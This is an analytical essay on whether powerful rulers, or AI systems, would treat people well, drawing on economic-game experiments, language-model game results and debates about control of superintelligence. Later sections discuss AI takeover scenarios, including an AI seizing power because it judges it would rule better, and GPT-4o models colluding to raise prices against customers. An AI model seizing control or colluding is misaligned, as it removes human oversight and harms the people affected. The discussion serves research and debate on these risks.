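Even if power changed nobody, rulers could be worse than average if the people who seek or obtain power differ from people in general (a selection effect). A small advantage can matter a great deal if it applies repeatedly. Suppose that 1.2% of people are psychopaths, the lower of the two estimates given earlier, and that they are twice as likely as others to win each of five promotions. The ratio of psychopaths to others will then be 32 times higher at the top, and psychopaths will make up 28% of the people there. If they are only 10% more likely to win each promotion, they will make up 1.9%.

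The evidence from business suggests a smaller advantage. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled research on psychopathic traits and leadership. According to Medical Brief's *Concern over psycho executives overblown*, corporate leaders did not have substantially more of these traits than other people, but men who had them were more likely to become leaders and got better ratings as leaders. Landay and Harms explain that such people can also be bold, which others find attractive.

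Big Think reports much higher figures, including estimates of 3.5% and 12% for psychopathy or psychopathic traits among senior managers, and one analysis in which a fifth of chief executives might be psychopaths. The 3.5% estimate is about three times the 1.2% estimate for the general population but below the 4.5% estimate, so it may not show any excess. People can also do great harm without being psychopaths. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes six chief executives involved in enormous frauds, none of whom reached the diagnostic threshold for psychopathy, though their scores were above average.

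Politicians rarely take personality tests for researchers, so the evidence about them is worse. Alessandro Nai and Emanuela Toros used experts' ratings and found that autocrats scored higher than other political leaders on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. But the experts knew what the autocrats had done in office and may have inferred their personalities from it. The ratings also can't show whether the autocrats were already like that before they gained power. Business careers are a poor guide here too, because someone who seizes a country may have to jail or kill rivals to do it.

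### Rulers whom few could stop

Political scientists who compare countries over time, such as Christian Davenport, generally find that democratic governments torture, imprison and kill fewer of their own people than autocratic ones do. This could be because elections and courts restrain leaders, because cruel people do better in dictatorships, or because poverty and civil war make both dictatorship and repression more likely.

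Leopold II ruled two countries under different systems. As king of Belgium, he had to work with an elected parliament, but from 1885 to 1908 he was also the personal ruler of the Congo Free State. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labour and extended the vote. In the Congo, his agents took hostages and killed people to force villagers to collect rubber. Historians often put the loss of life in the millions, though nobody had taken a census. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold behaved differently because he needed the support of many people in Belgium and hardly anyone in the Congo.

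The king was the same man in both places, so his character alone can't explain the difference. But the Congolese were also foreigners whom most Europeans of the time regarded as inferior, so parochialism may explain much of it. Bueno de Mesquita points out that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later plundered the same country. Mobutu's rule was much less deadly than Leopold's, however, so both explanations may be partly right.

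The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random. Economic growth often changed noticeably after the death of an autocrat, for better or worse, but not after the death of a democratic leader. This suggests that a country with few checks on its ruler depends heavily on who that ruler is, although growth is not a measure of a ruler's kindness.

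An autocrat's cruelty can also come from fear. Milan Svolik found that coups by insiders removed more than two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. A ruler who fears a coup may kill potential rivals and pay off generals with money that could have bought medicine, even if he would prefer a healthy population. Some people therefore expect a completely secure ruler to behave better.

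Some rulers do harm partly because they don't know what is happening. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from villages that had none to spare. Tens of millions of people probably died in the famine that followed. Yet Mao Zedong was partly to blame for his own ignorance. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's doubts, which taught officials not to report bad news. Making a ruler secure from overthrow would not solve this problem, since subordinates might still fear him.

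Some powerful rulers seem to have become kinder. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in the third century BCE and then had inscriptions carved expressing his remorse for the deaths and his concern for the welfare of people and animals. Much of what we know about his change of heart comes from these inscriptions, so it is partly his own account. He also kept Kalinga and warned the forest peoples on his borders that he could still punish them.

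None of these rulers had decisive control, because each needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could desert, rebel or work badly. This dependence gave them reasons to be cruel, such as fear of a coup, but also reasons to keep their subjects alive and reasonably content. A ruler who depended on nobody would have neither set of reasons, so people's treatment would depend much more on what the ruler wanted for them.

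## What can designers of AI systems take from this evidence?

Designers of a value-aligned system have to decide which human values it should have. "Human values" can mean what people do, what they say they value, the norms they enforce on each other, or what they would endorse after careful thought, and these can be very different.

Suppose Maria has $10 to divide between herself and a stranger from another town. She gives him $2. In a survey a week earlier, she said that people should share windfalls equally, which would have meant giving $5. Her neighbours shame anyone who is stingy towards people from their own town but think they owe outsiders nothing, so by local norms she could have given nothing. Later she learns that the stranger had gone without dinner, and she decides on reflection that she should have given him all $10. An AI system modelled on Maria could give $2, $5, nothing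 or $10, depending on whether it copied her action, her survey answer, her town's norms or her later judgment.

Maria is invented, but real people also act in ways they don't approve of. In the Swiss leadership experiment, most students who gained power exploited their followers, though hardly any had called that responsible. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured norms by asking people whether each choice in an economic game was "socially appropriate", meaning that most people would agree it was correct or ethical. But what people approve of can also differ from what they enforce. Students in Athens punished generous contributors about as harshly as free riders, though presumably few would have called generosity unethical. A system that learned from those punishments would learn to contribute less.

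### From what people do to what a system should do

David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. People in dictator games give away 28% of their money on average, but it doesn't follow that an AI system should give away 28%. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a system should do whatever people usually do, which is implausible because people in many societies once usually accepted slavery.

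*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that choices are a poor record even of what the chooser values, because they also reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts work ahead of family makes the same choices whether out of ambition or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to correct for this by ignoring choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. But somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and can't do so from the choices alone. A ranking of preferences also leaves out people's reasons, so the rejection of slavery looks like nothing more than a change of taste.

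Edelman and colleagues want designers to use "thick" models of value, which would record why people care about something and whether they would still endorse it on reflection. They acknowledge that this work is mostly theoretical. Reflection doesn't remove Hume's problem, because what Maria would endorse is another fact about Maria. Designers still need the premise that people's considered judgments should guide a system. This premise is easier to defend than the one about usual conduct, but people may disagree even after long reflection. Designers must then choose between their judgments or find a fair procedure for choosing.

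Evidence about conduct can still show which arrangements are feasible and where people agree. A scheme that needs everyone to keep contributing regardless of what others do will probably fail, because hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. Cappelen's players disagreed about fair shares, but people in nearly every country studied were more likely to return a lost wallet if it contained money. A rule against taking other people's property would therefore probably have wider support than a rule about how much to give away.

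Finally, the evidence gives designers reason to check whose interests their data leave out. Animals and future people make no choices for a system to learn from, so they appear in the data only through how others treat them. For example, a system that copied the average shopper's choices would give very little weight to a chicken's suffering.

### Learning altruism by watching people play

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, argue that AI systems should learn the values of the community they work in, as children do. They tested this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program is given somebody's actions and looks for rewards that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most.

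In one study, 300 American adults, 190 White and 110 Latino, played a cooking game. Each player had one side of a kitchen and 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as possible. In the first round, the participant's onions were near the stove and the other cook's were far away. The other cook, secretly a simple program, called for help whenever it passed a shared counter empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion there, but this took time away from their own soup. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

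For each group, a learning program estimated a set of rewards, worked out how an agent seeking those rewards would play, compared that with how people had played, and adjusted its estimate. If an onion in a player's own pot is worth 1, the program estimated that the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to Latino participants and 0.08 to White participants.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied these weights to a different problem. An agent with five units of money could repeatedly donate one unit to a poorer agent, and both had unpredictable expenses. The researchers replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has money", and made the same substitution for the agent's own onions. The agent with the Latino participants' weights donated more often.

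This shows that a learned weight can guide choices in a new setting, but not that the agent had learned how Latino people give. An agent that puts more weight on someone else having money will tend to donate more. The researchers linked onions to money by hand, and left it to future work to check whether Latino participants would really donate more than White ones.

The weights also aren't estimates of β, because the reward depends only on whether the other agent has any money, so a second unit adds no immediate reward. The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out, but this seemingly humane pattern comes partly from how the researchers defined the reward.

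The human data have limits too. Participants received a flat payment, so sharing an onion lost them points but no money. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, which could have affected the comparison. Individuals varied much more than the group averages did, so an agent that treated everyone as average for their group would be wrong about many of them.

Participants who received onions from the program in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those who received none shared about as much as before. A minute of help therefore changed the behaviour from which the method infers a group's values.

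Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system could learn a community's prejudices the same way it learns the community's generosity. They suggest filtering what the system learns and does. But a filter needs a standard for what counts as prejudice, and designers can't get that standard from the conduct of a prejudiced community.

### Measuring a model's preferences and changing them

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that evaluators have a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play economic games, then estimate which preferences would explain its choices. Developers could retrain the model to fit a chosen formula, and evaluators could test it in situations outside its training.

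In a trial of this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games in both roles, with varying payoffs. Its estimated aversion to being ahead, which corresponds to β, was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people in the same games. Its aversion to being behind was close to the human level.

The researchers also estimated a "Kantian" weight, κ, on doing what would work out well if everyone did it. In the formula that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed, a player who chooses x while the partner chooses y values this at

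(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the player's actual payoff and π(x, x) is what the player would get if the partner made the same choice. In Okasha's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 11, and defecting is worth 20(1 − κ) + 5κ, or 20 − 15κ. The player therefore cooperates if κ is above 0.6. The human estimate was 0.10, and GPT-4o's was indistinguishable from zero.

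A β of 0.67 would make GPT-4o remarkably generous, since it would give up a dollar to give someone poorer a dollar. But its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and they had little connection to its predictions of what the other player would do. Chen and colleagues call it "nice but naïve". If a model's choices don't depend on what other players will receive, a weight on those players' payoffs may summarise the choices without explaining them.

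Telling GPT-4o to be selfish or to reason like Kant changed its average behaviour only modestly. Training it further on a few hundred artificial examples changed it more. Each example gave a set of payoffs, the choice that a formula recommended and a written rationale. One version of the model learned from examples based on a purely self-interested formula, and another from examples based on a formula with a Kantian weight. Each version's estimated preferences moved towards its formula, as expected when the test resembles the training.

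Outside the games, the Kantian version scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, while the original scored 0.22. The Kantian version also did better on a test of social bias, but it made things up as often as the original.

Chen and colleagues also had pairs of models act as competing sellers and instructed them not to undermine profits. The original GPT-4o cooperated with its rival, and prices rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. This cooperation hurt customers, who were not players in the game. A high cooperation score is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats people outside the group it is cooperating with.

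The Kantian version resisted stable collusion. This is odd, because two sellers who each choose the price that would earn them the most if both charged it should choose the monopoly price. Perhaps the model learned a general moral tone from the written rationales and not the formula itself. If so, the formula is less useful for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, and that predictability is one of the method's main attractions.

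A company could also train a model to recognise famous games and play them nicely. To detect this, Chen and colleagues would vary the payoffs and the story around them, and treat fair play that ignores payoffs as suspicious. They would also require new tests whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. They don't claim that Kantian reasoning is the only correct morality. Their method could make a developer's choice of values easier to inspect, but it doesn't determine which values to choose.

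### People behave differently when they train an AI

Systems that learn from people can also change how people behave. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to offers in ultimatum games over $10. About half were told that an AI would train on their answers and that they would encounter it in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the rest did. In a second experiment, people also rejected more of these offers when only others would encounter the AI.

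Being fair cost participants very little in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). They received 5% of their earnings from one of 24 rounds, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them an average of about 0.6 cents. But people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often even after hearing that their answers would no longer train an AI.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to offers from them or from other people. To make money, they could have taught it to accept low offers, but they still rejected unfair ones. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition, though people with a considered commitment to fairness would do the same.

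Other experiments are less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used people's choices in dictator games to train an algorithm that would affect later participants. People who knew this became more prosocial only if the algorithm might also harm them. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) found that people chose more selfishly when their decisions had less influence on the algorithm, and that the algorithm then favoured selfish decisions too. Large AI systems learn from so many people that hardly any of them feel responsible for the result.

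The behavior a system observes also depends on whom people are dealing with. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated both alike. A developer who judged Americans by how they treat AI agents would underestimate how much they cooperate with each other.

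Treiman and colleagues regard the change in behaviour as a source of bias, which is right if the developer wants to know what people normally do. But someone who rejects a low offer to teach an AI fairness is showing how they want the AI to behave, which may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. People can also deliberately teach an AI to behave badly. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours of its release.

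### What language models do in the games

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so one might expect them to play roughly as people do. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model. These are the results, in percent:

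| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning models cooperated less in almost every comparison, though they still gave about as much as people do in the dictator game, or more. In repeated public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners by free riding on them.

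Li and Shirado see a parallel with the theory that people are generous by instinct and selfish after thinking, but the evidence for that theory in humans is weak. A simpler explanation is that reasoning models treat the game as a maths problem and find the answer that earns the player the most points. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, which cut its cooperation from 96% to as little as 33%. In one of these trials, the steps included a reminder to ensure self-interest, so the model may have become less cooperative partly because the steps gave it a selfish goal.

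Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, gave ten models randomly chosen ages, incomes, jobs and personalities, then had each play thousands of dictator games. Most models nearly always gave either nothing or half. The two-weight formula predicts the same pattern for people, whose gifts actually vary much more. Richer characters gave more in some model families and less in others. Assigning a model a human identity therefore did not reliably make it behave like a human.

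Newer results vary even more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for Google's models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5%. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so some of OpenAI's apparent decline may come from comparing models of different sizes.

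The last round of a ten-round game is informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges it may simply not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game.

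Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model from Meta. A larger Llama model offered about 92% of $10 to another AI when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a person. A developer who tested it only in the first role would be badly misled about how it would advise a customer.

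Even a model that starts out like a human may not respond to others like one. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models contributed close to the human level in the first round of the public goods game, but none was still close in the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one showed the usual human decline. None of the twelve models tested matched human giving in the dictator game.

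### Is generosity evidence if it costs nothing?

People in these games usually give up money they could have spent, but a language model that gives away $5 loses nothing. Its generous answer could come from a stable disposition, training to sound polite, descriptions of the game in its training data, or its instructions. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in ultimatum games, and the models almost always chose a matching strategy. Selfish answers are just as ambiguous. GPT-5 Nano may have defected because it treated the task as scoring points, and it might never cheat a real customer.

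One response is to test models with choices that have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out whichever tasks they chose. Models picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This is better evidence than a stated preference because the choice determined what the model did next. But it's unclear whether tedious work is a loss to a model in the way that losing money is to a person. The study also didn't test whether models will make sacrifices for others.

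But designers could use a model's answers in low-stakes games, even without knowing whether it had sacrificed anything, if those answers reliably predicted its conduct when someone's money or safety was at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested a small part of this. It estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, including simple choices about dividing money, and used the estimates to predict what the models would do in three social dilemmas where their own payoff, other players' payoffs and the environment were in conflict. The estimates did not predict behaviour consistently.

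Estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour had some consistency. Abels and colleagues allowed for short-sighted planning and random mistakes, which a simpler method could have misclassified as selfishness or kindness. But all three dilemmas were games. A developer who wants to know whether a model will be fair to strangers while negotiating for a client would learn more from realistic negotiations in which misleading the other side would benefit the client. Preferably, nothing would suggest to the model that it was being tested.

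## Would a person or small group in control of powerful AI act well?

Every ruler in history has needed other people, but an AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and farmers would remove that need. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd imagines one person in command of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. The ASI obeys its owner and has no rival. Herd thinks such a ruler would probably treat people well.

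### Herd's argument

His first premise is that most people wish others more good than ill. This is a low bar. Someone who rarely thinks about strangers but would be mildly pleased to see them do well clears it, and Herd thinks even most psychopaths do. He reads history in the same way. Nobles in late imperial Russia exploited their serfs, he argues, mainly because kinder treatment would have made the nobles poorer, and seldom because they enjoyed cruelty. (He admits that everything he knows about this period came from asking AI models.)

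The second premise is that a ruler whose power is secure no longer has to fear rivals or compete with them. Past rulers who lost power risked death for themselves and their families, which made many of them ruthless. The third is that, with enough abundance, the ruler could make everyone rich by giving an order and would hardly notice the expense.

The fourth premise is that honest advice from the ASI would correct the ruler's mistakes. Herd blames much of the death toll under dictators on ignorance. He illustrates the bad information they get with a Soviet regional party chief who assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

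Herd concludes that secure power "purifies", so that most rulers would become better people over decades or centuries. He expects most of them to come to care about everyone's wellbeing and freedom while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. Along the way, a ruler might make self-indulgent demands, such as requiring everyone to celebrate a weekly holiday named after the ruler for a thousand years.

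He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He also says that the psychological evidence is indirect and that his estimates are too uncertain to bet the future on. He would rather slow down or pause AI development. He defends concentrated power only as possibly less dangerous than giving many people AI systems that can invent new weapons.

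The reason for that fear is simple arithmetic. If 1% of people would use a devastating weapon and 100 randomly chosen people have one, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who debated Herd, replies that defences will improve too, so someone else's AI can cure a virus made in a basement. Herd answers that a single weapon without a defence would be enough to cause disaster. Evidence about human kindness can't settle this disagreement about weapons, but it can test the four premises.

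### Cheap generosity and cheap cruelty

In the two-weight model, someone who is ahead will give up one unit to bring others m units if β, the weight they put on others when ahead, is above 1/(1 + m). Herd's ruler is always ahead, so only β matters. This helps Herd's case, because the average person puts negative weight on others only when they are behind.

The same model gives a rule for cruelty. If the ruler gives up one unit to destroy h units belonging to others, U changes by −(1 − β) − βh. This is positive when β is below −1/(h − 1). The thresholds look like this:

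| Units others gain or lose for each unit the ruler gives up | Ruler helps if β is above | Ruler harms if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 |

When a person can give up one unit to raise or lower others' payoffs by three, it takes twice as much ill will to make them harm others as it takes goodwill to make them help. This difference nearly disappears as the ratio grows. At a million to one, even a minuscule weight β on others' payoffs leads a ruler to make people rich if it is positive and to ruin them if it is negative. So the small sacrifice that generosity requires is reassuring only if we are confident that β is positive.

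Experiments give some reason to believe that a person or small group in control of powerful AI would act well, but less than Herd's argument needs. On Kerschbamer's test, between 19% and 29% of people in the general-population samples counted as selfish, envious or spiteful. Many of them could put a weight on others' welfare that is too small for the test to detect, but that weight could equally be positive or negative.

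People also put different weights on different groups. Herd accepts that a ruler may hold grudges against some kinds of people but expects the average weight to be good. Suppose a ruler puts a weight of 0.01 on 99% of the population and −0.01 on a despised 1%. The average is positive, yet at a million to one this ruler would enrich the majority and persecute the minority. Few people in experiments seem to put a negative weight on outsiders in general, but the German students who chose to harm far-right supporters apparently put a negative weight on that group.

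Even a ruler who gives some positive weight to everyone's welfare may treat people badly, because the ruler decides what counts as a benefit. Cousin_it imagines a ruler who puts gay people through conversion therapy, or who tries to create a new type of citizen, as Soviet ideologists hoped to. Such a ruler could sincerely believe these people will be better off.

A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* objects that people who hurt others for a small profit are already evil, and that taking away the profit doesn't make them good. Herd replies that they don't have to be good, as long as they have more empathy than sadism. He is right that a thief who has everything poses little danger to other people's property, but a ruler who controls ASI may still want things that abundance can't provide.

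### What would still be scarce?

A ruler gives up little by sharing resources only if they have no better use for them. A reader of Tom Davidson's work on AI takeovers, discussed below, points out that people in rich countries keep wanting more long after they have enough to eat, and share little of what they have with strangers. The reader suggests that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the last but always matters a little.

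If this is true of both the ruler and everyone else, and the ruler gives away a share s of total wealth W, the two-weight formula becomes

U = (1 − β) ln((1 − s)W) + β ln(sW)

U is highest when s = β, whatever W is. A ruler with a β of 0.001 would therefore give away 0.1%, however rich he became. If the economy were a million times its present size, 0.1% of it would be a thousand times everything the world now produces. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* similarly argues that most people might be all right even under an extreme dictatorship, because ASI could create such abundance.

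Cousin_it is less hopeful. He thinks today's homelessness, which we could easily prevent, shows how little natural goodness we can count on. The formula suggests that Herd is closer to right about material goods, since even a very small share of an enormous economy could end homelessness. But the formula applies to a single ruler. If several compete, as cousin_it expects, those who spend the least on their subjects will have the most left to compete with and will probably win.

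The formula also doesn't protect people who are in the way. Cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans for anything, and not being needed did not save them. Herd cites the same case to show that people do terrible things for resources, in this case land. A ruler with access to other planets would have much less reason to take anyone's land, but he might still lose interest in the people on it, because an ASI could create beings he liked better.

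Status is harder to make abundant than food, because only one person can be the most admired in the world. Another reader notes that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd answers that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. That is plausible, but he also considers a ruler who has the ASI make everyone think highly of him, and says this need not be very harmful in itself. Such control over opinion would undermine Herd's own argument, which relies on critics to tell the ruler when he is wrong.

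### Does safety make people kinder?

There is some evidence that people behave better once hardship ends. The Ik apparently shared again after the famine, and being short of money probably made poor Dutch households less likely to forward letters. Coups have also been frequent, which supports Herd's claim that many rulers had good reason to be afraid.

But the leaders in the Swiss experiment were already safe. Their followers had no way to punish them, and most of the leaders who gained power still exploited their followers. Safety alone was therefore not enough to make them kind. These leaders had money to gain, which Herd's ruler would not need, so Herd's argument has to rest mainly on abundance.

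One of the debate's readers argues that extreme comfort would make a ruler complacent, because people usually improve morally when something goes wrong in their lives. He asks us to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one. This child seems unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. The comparison is unfair because an adult ruler would start with a formed character, but it does illustrate that removing a ruler's reasons to be cruel doesn't give him a reason to become wiser.

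The evidence about wealth supports the same conclusion. Rich people are much safer than poor people, yet only slightly more prosocial. Nobody has studied a person with complete security, so Herd has to extend this weak trend far beyond the data.

### Would the ruler listen?

Herd thinks an ASI would flatter its owner only on request. Ordinary self-deception is mostly unconscious, but a ruler who tells an adviser to soften the truth does so consciously. Herd considers asking for flattery a weakness that we shouldn't expect in someone strong enough to take over the world.

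Yet many people in the experiments on moral wiggle room knowingly avoided the truth, when acting on it could have cost them money. A ruler with unlimited wealth would have less reason to worry about money, but he might still want to avoid learning that a project he loved was hurting millions of people. In a footnote, Herd expects rulers to ask for flattery, because people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that deliberate self-blinding is unlikely.

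Cousin_it thinks rulers would choose a yes-man from the start. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) similarly conclude in *The importance of AI character* that people who want to seize power unethically will typically ignore an AI's objections or tell it to behave differently. They still think an AI's character matters, because an AI could refuse to help with a coup or report it. But Herd's argument is about an AI that never disobeys, which rules out this safeguard.

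Even perfectly honest advice corrects only some errors. An ASI could have told Mao that the harvest reports were false. It could also tell a ruler exactly how much pain his policies cause, but that would help only if he cared. Many people know roughly how factory-farmed animals live and still eat them. Herd lists a comparable mistake among the risks, in which a ruler never recognises that some AI systems can suffer.

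How an adviser presents the truth also matters. One reader points out that an honest AI could encourage the ruler to resolve contradictions in his moral beliefs, but could also tell him, correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. If this is right, the ruler's eventual values would depend heavily on whoever trained the AI, and less on his own prosociality than Herd supposes.

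### Would more time help?

Herd finds it hard to believe that someone with centuries to think would stick with a petty or unimaginative future. The reader who proposed the three-year-old takes him to mean that the ruler has a small chance each day of making the request that leads to moral growth, and so would almost certainly make it given enough days.

But he could make a different request first. Suppose the chance each day is p that he begins serious moral reflection, and q that he does something that rules it out permanently, such as having the ASI remove his capacity for doubt. The chance that reflection comes first is

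p/(p + q)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 3 in 10,000, this is 25%, however long he lives. Extra time helps only if he avoids irreversible mistakes. Herd thinks people rarely bind themselves this way, because it means giving up freedom. Herd may be right about deliberate promises, but someone can rule out an option without noticing, for example by changing his personality to enjoy life more.

Reflection also doesn't necessarily lead people to care about a wider group, since many respondents in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues apparently thought it right to favour compatriots. Spending a few minutes on a questionnaire is very different from reflecting for a century, but favouritism that people endorse may well survive more thinking.

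When the reader doubted that rulers would improve, Herd replied that their values would not have to change, because the average person's values would already produce good results given enough power and intelligence. This makes the argument simpler, but moral growth was supposed to protect against a bad start, and without it everything depends on the ruler's initial values.

### Who would get control?

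Those weights would belong to whoever won control, and that person may be far from average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of people are malevolent and that they are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control. The share of controllers who are malevolent is then

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.1/1.09

or about 9%. This is close to the top of Herd's range for very bad outcomes, even though 99% of people in the example are not malevolent. If malevolent people were a hundred times as likely to gain control, they would make up about half of the controllers.

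Nobody knows how much more common malevolent people are in powerful positions than elsewhere. Herd accepts that they are over-represented there, but adds that many people gain power because others trust them. Corporate leaders do not seem to have many more psychopathic traits than other people. Taking over the world differs from rising in a company, though, because it excludes anyone who would refuse to do it. Herd suggests that good people would overcome their scruples if their AI told them that the alternative was a catastrophe. This may be true, but it would still mean that only people willing to override ordinary moral rules could end up in control.

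Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler. If three people gain control independently and each has a 9% chance of being malevolent, there is a less than 0.1% chance that all three are malevolent, but about a 25% chance that at least one is. The group is much safer than one ruler if its members must agree before they act, but more dangerous if any of them can act alone. The members of real groups also aren't selected independently, since a malevolent leader is likely to choose similar or obedient partners.

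Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-ideal future, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate considers only the benefits of moral diversity. It would probably be higher if it also accounted for the unfairness of concentrating power and the tendency of many routes to power to select worse people.

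### Would an AI in control be kinder?

If giving people this much power is risky, giving it to an AI might seem better. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that leaders at Meta and OpenAI have spoken out against any such handover. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task.

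That dispute is about a voluntary handover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) considers seizures of power instead. He calls it a rough research note, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a random person does. Our ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from selfishness they could get away with, and people still sometimes benefit from it during their lives. Developers can try to reward a model only for good behaviour, and watch it much more closely than anyone can watch a child. He also thinks AI systems are less likely than people to be sadistic or vengeful, or to make enormous blunders.

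However, the average AI and the average person would not seize power, so Davidson compares the ones that would. This lowers our estimate of both, and it could lower our estimate of the AI more, because we know much less about what future systems will value. Suppose we score kindness so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. The people who seize power then average about −2.4, and the AI systems that do so average about −3.6, even though AI systems are kinder on average.

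Davidson thinks a cut-off like this is too simple. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. An AI that wants people to flourish could still take over because it thinks it would do a better job than they would. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He expects human takeovers to attract self-obsessed and callous people but, like Herd, allows that they might behave better once they were secure.

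His optimism about AI also depends on how companies train it. When he wrote in early 2025, the last stage of training mostly rewarded models for being helpful, honest and harmless, but he already expected companies to rely more on automated tasks, such as programming, where a computer checks the result. Such training can teach a system to use resources well and avoid anything that doesn't advance the task. These habits are useful in an employee, but an AI that ruled the world with them might spend the future on efficient work that benefits nobody.

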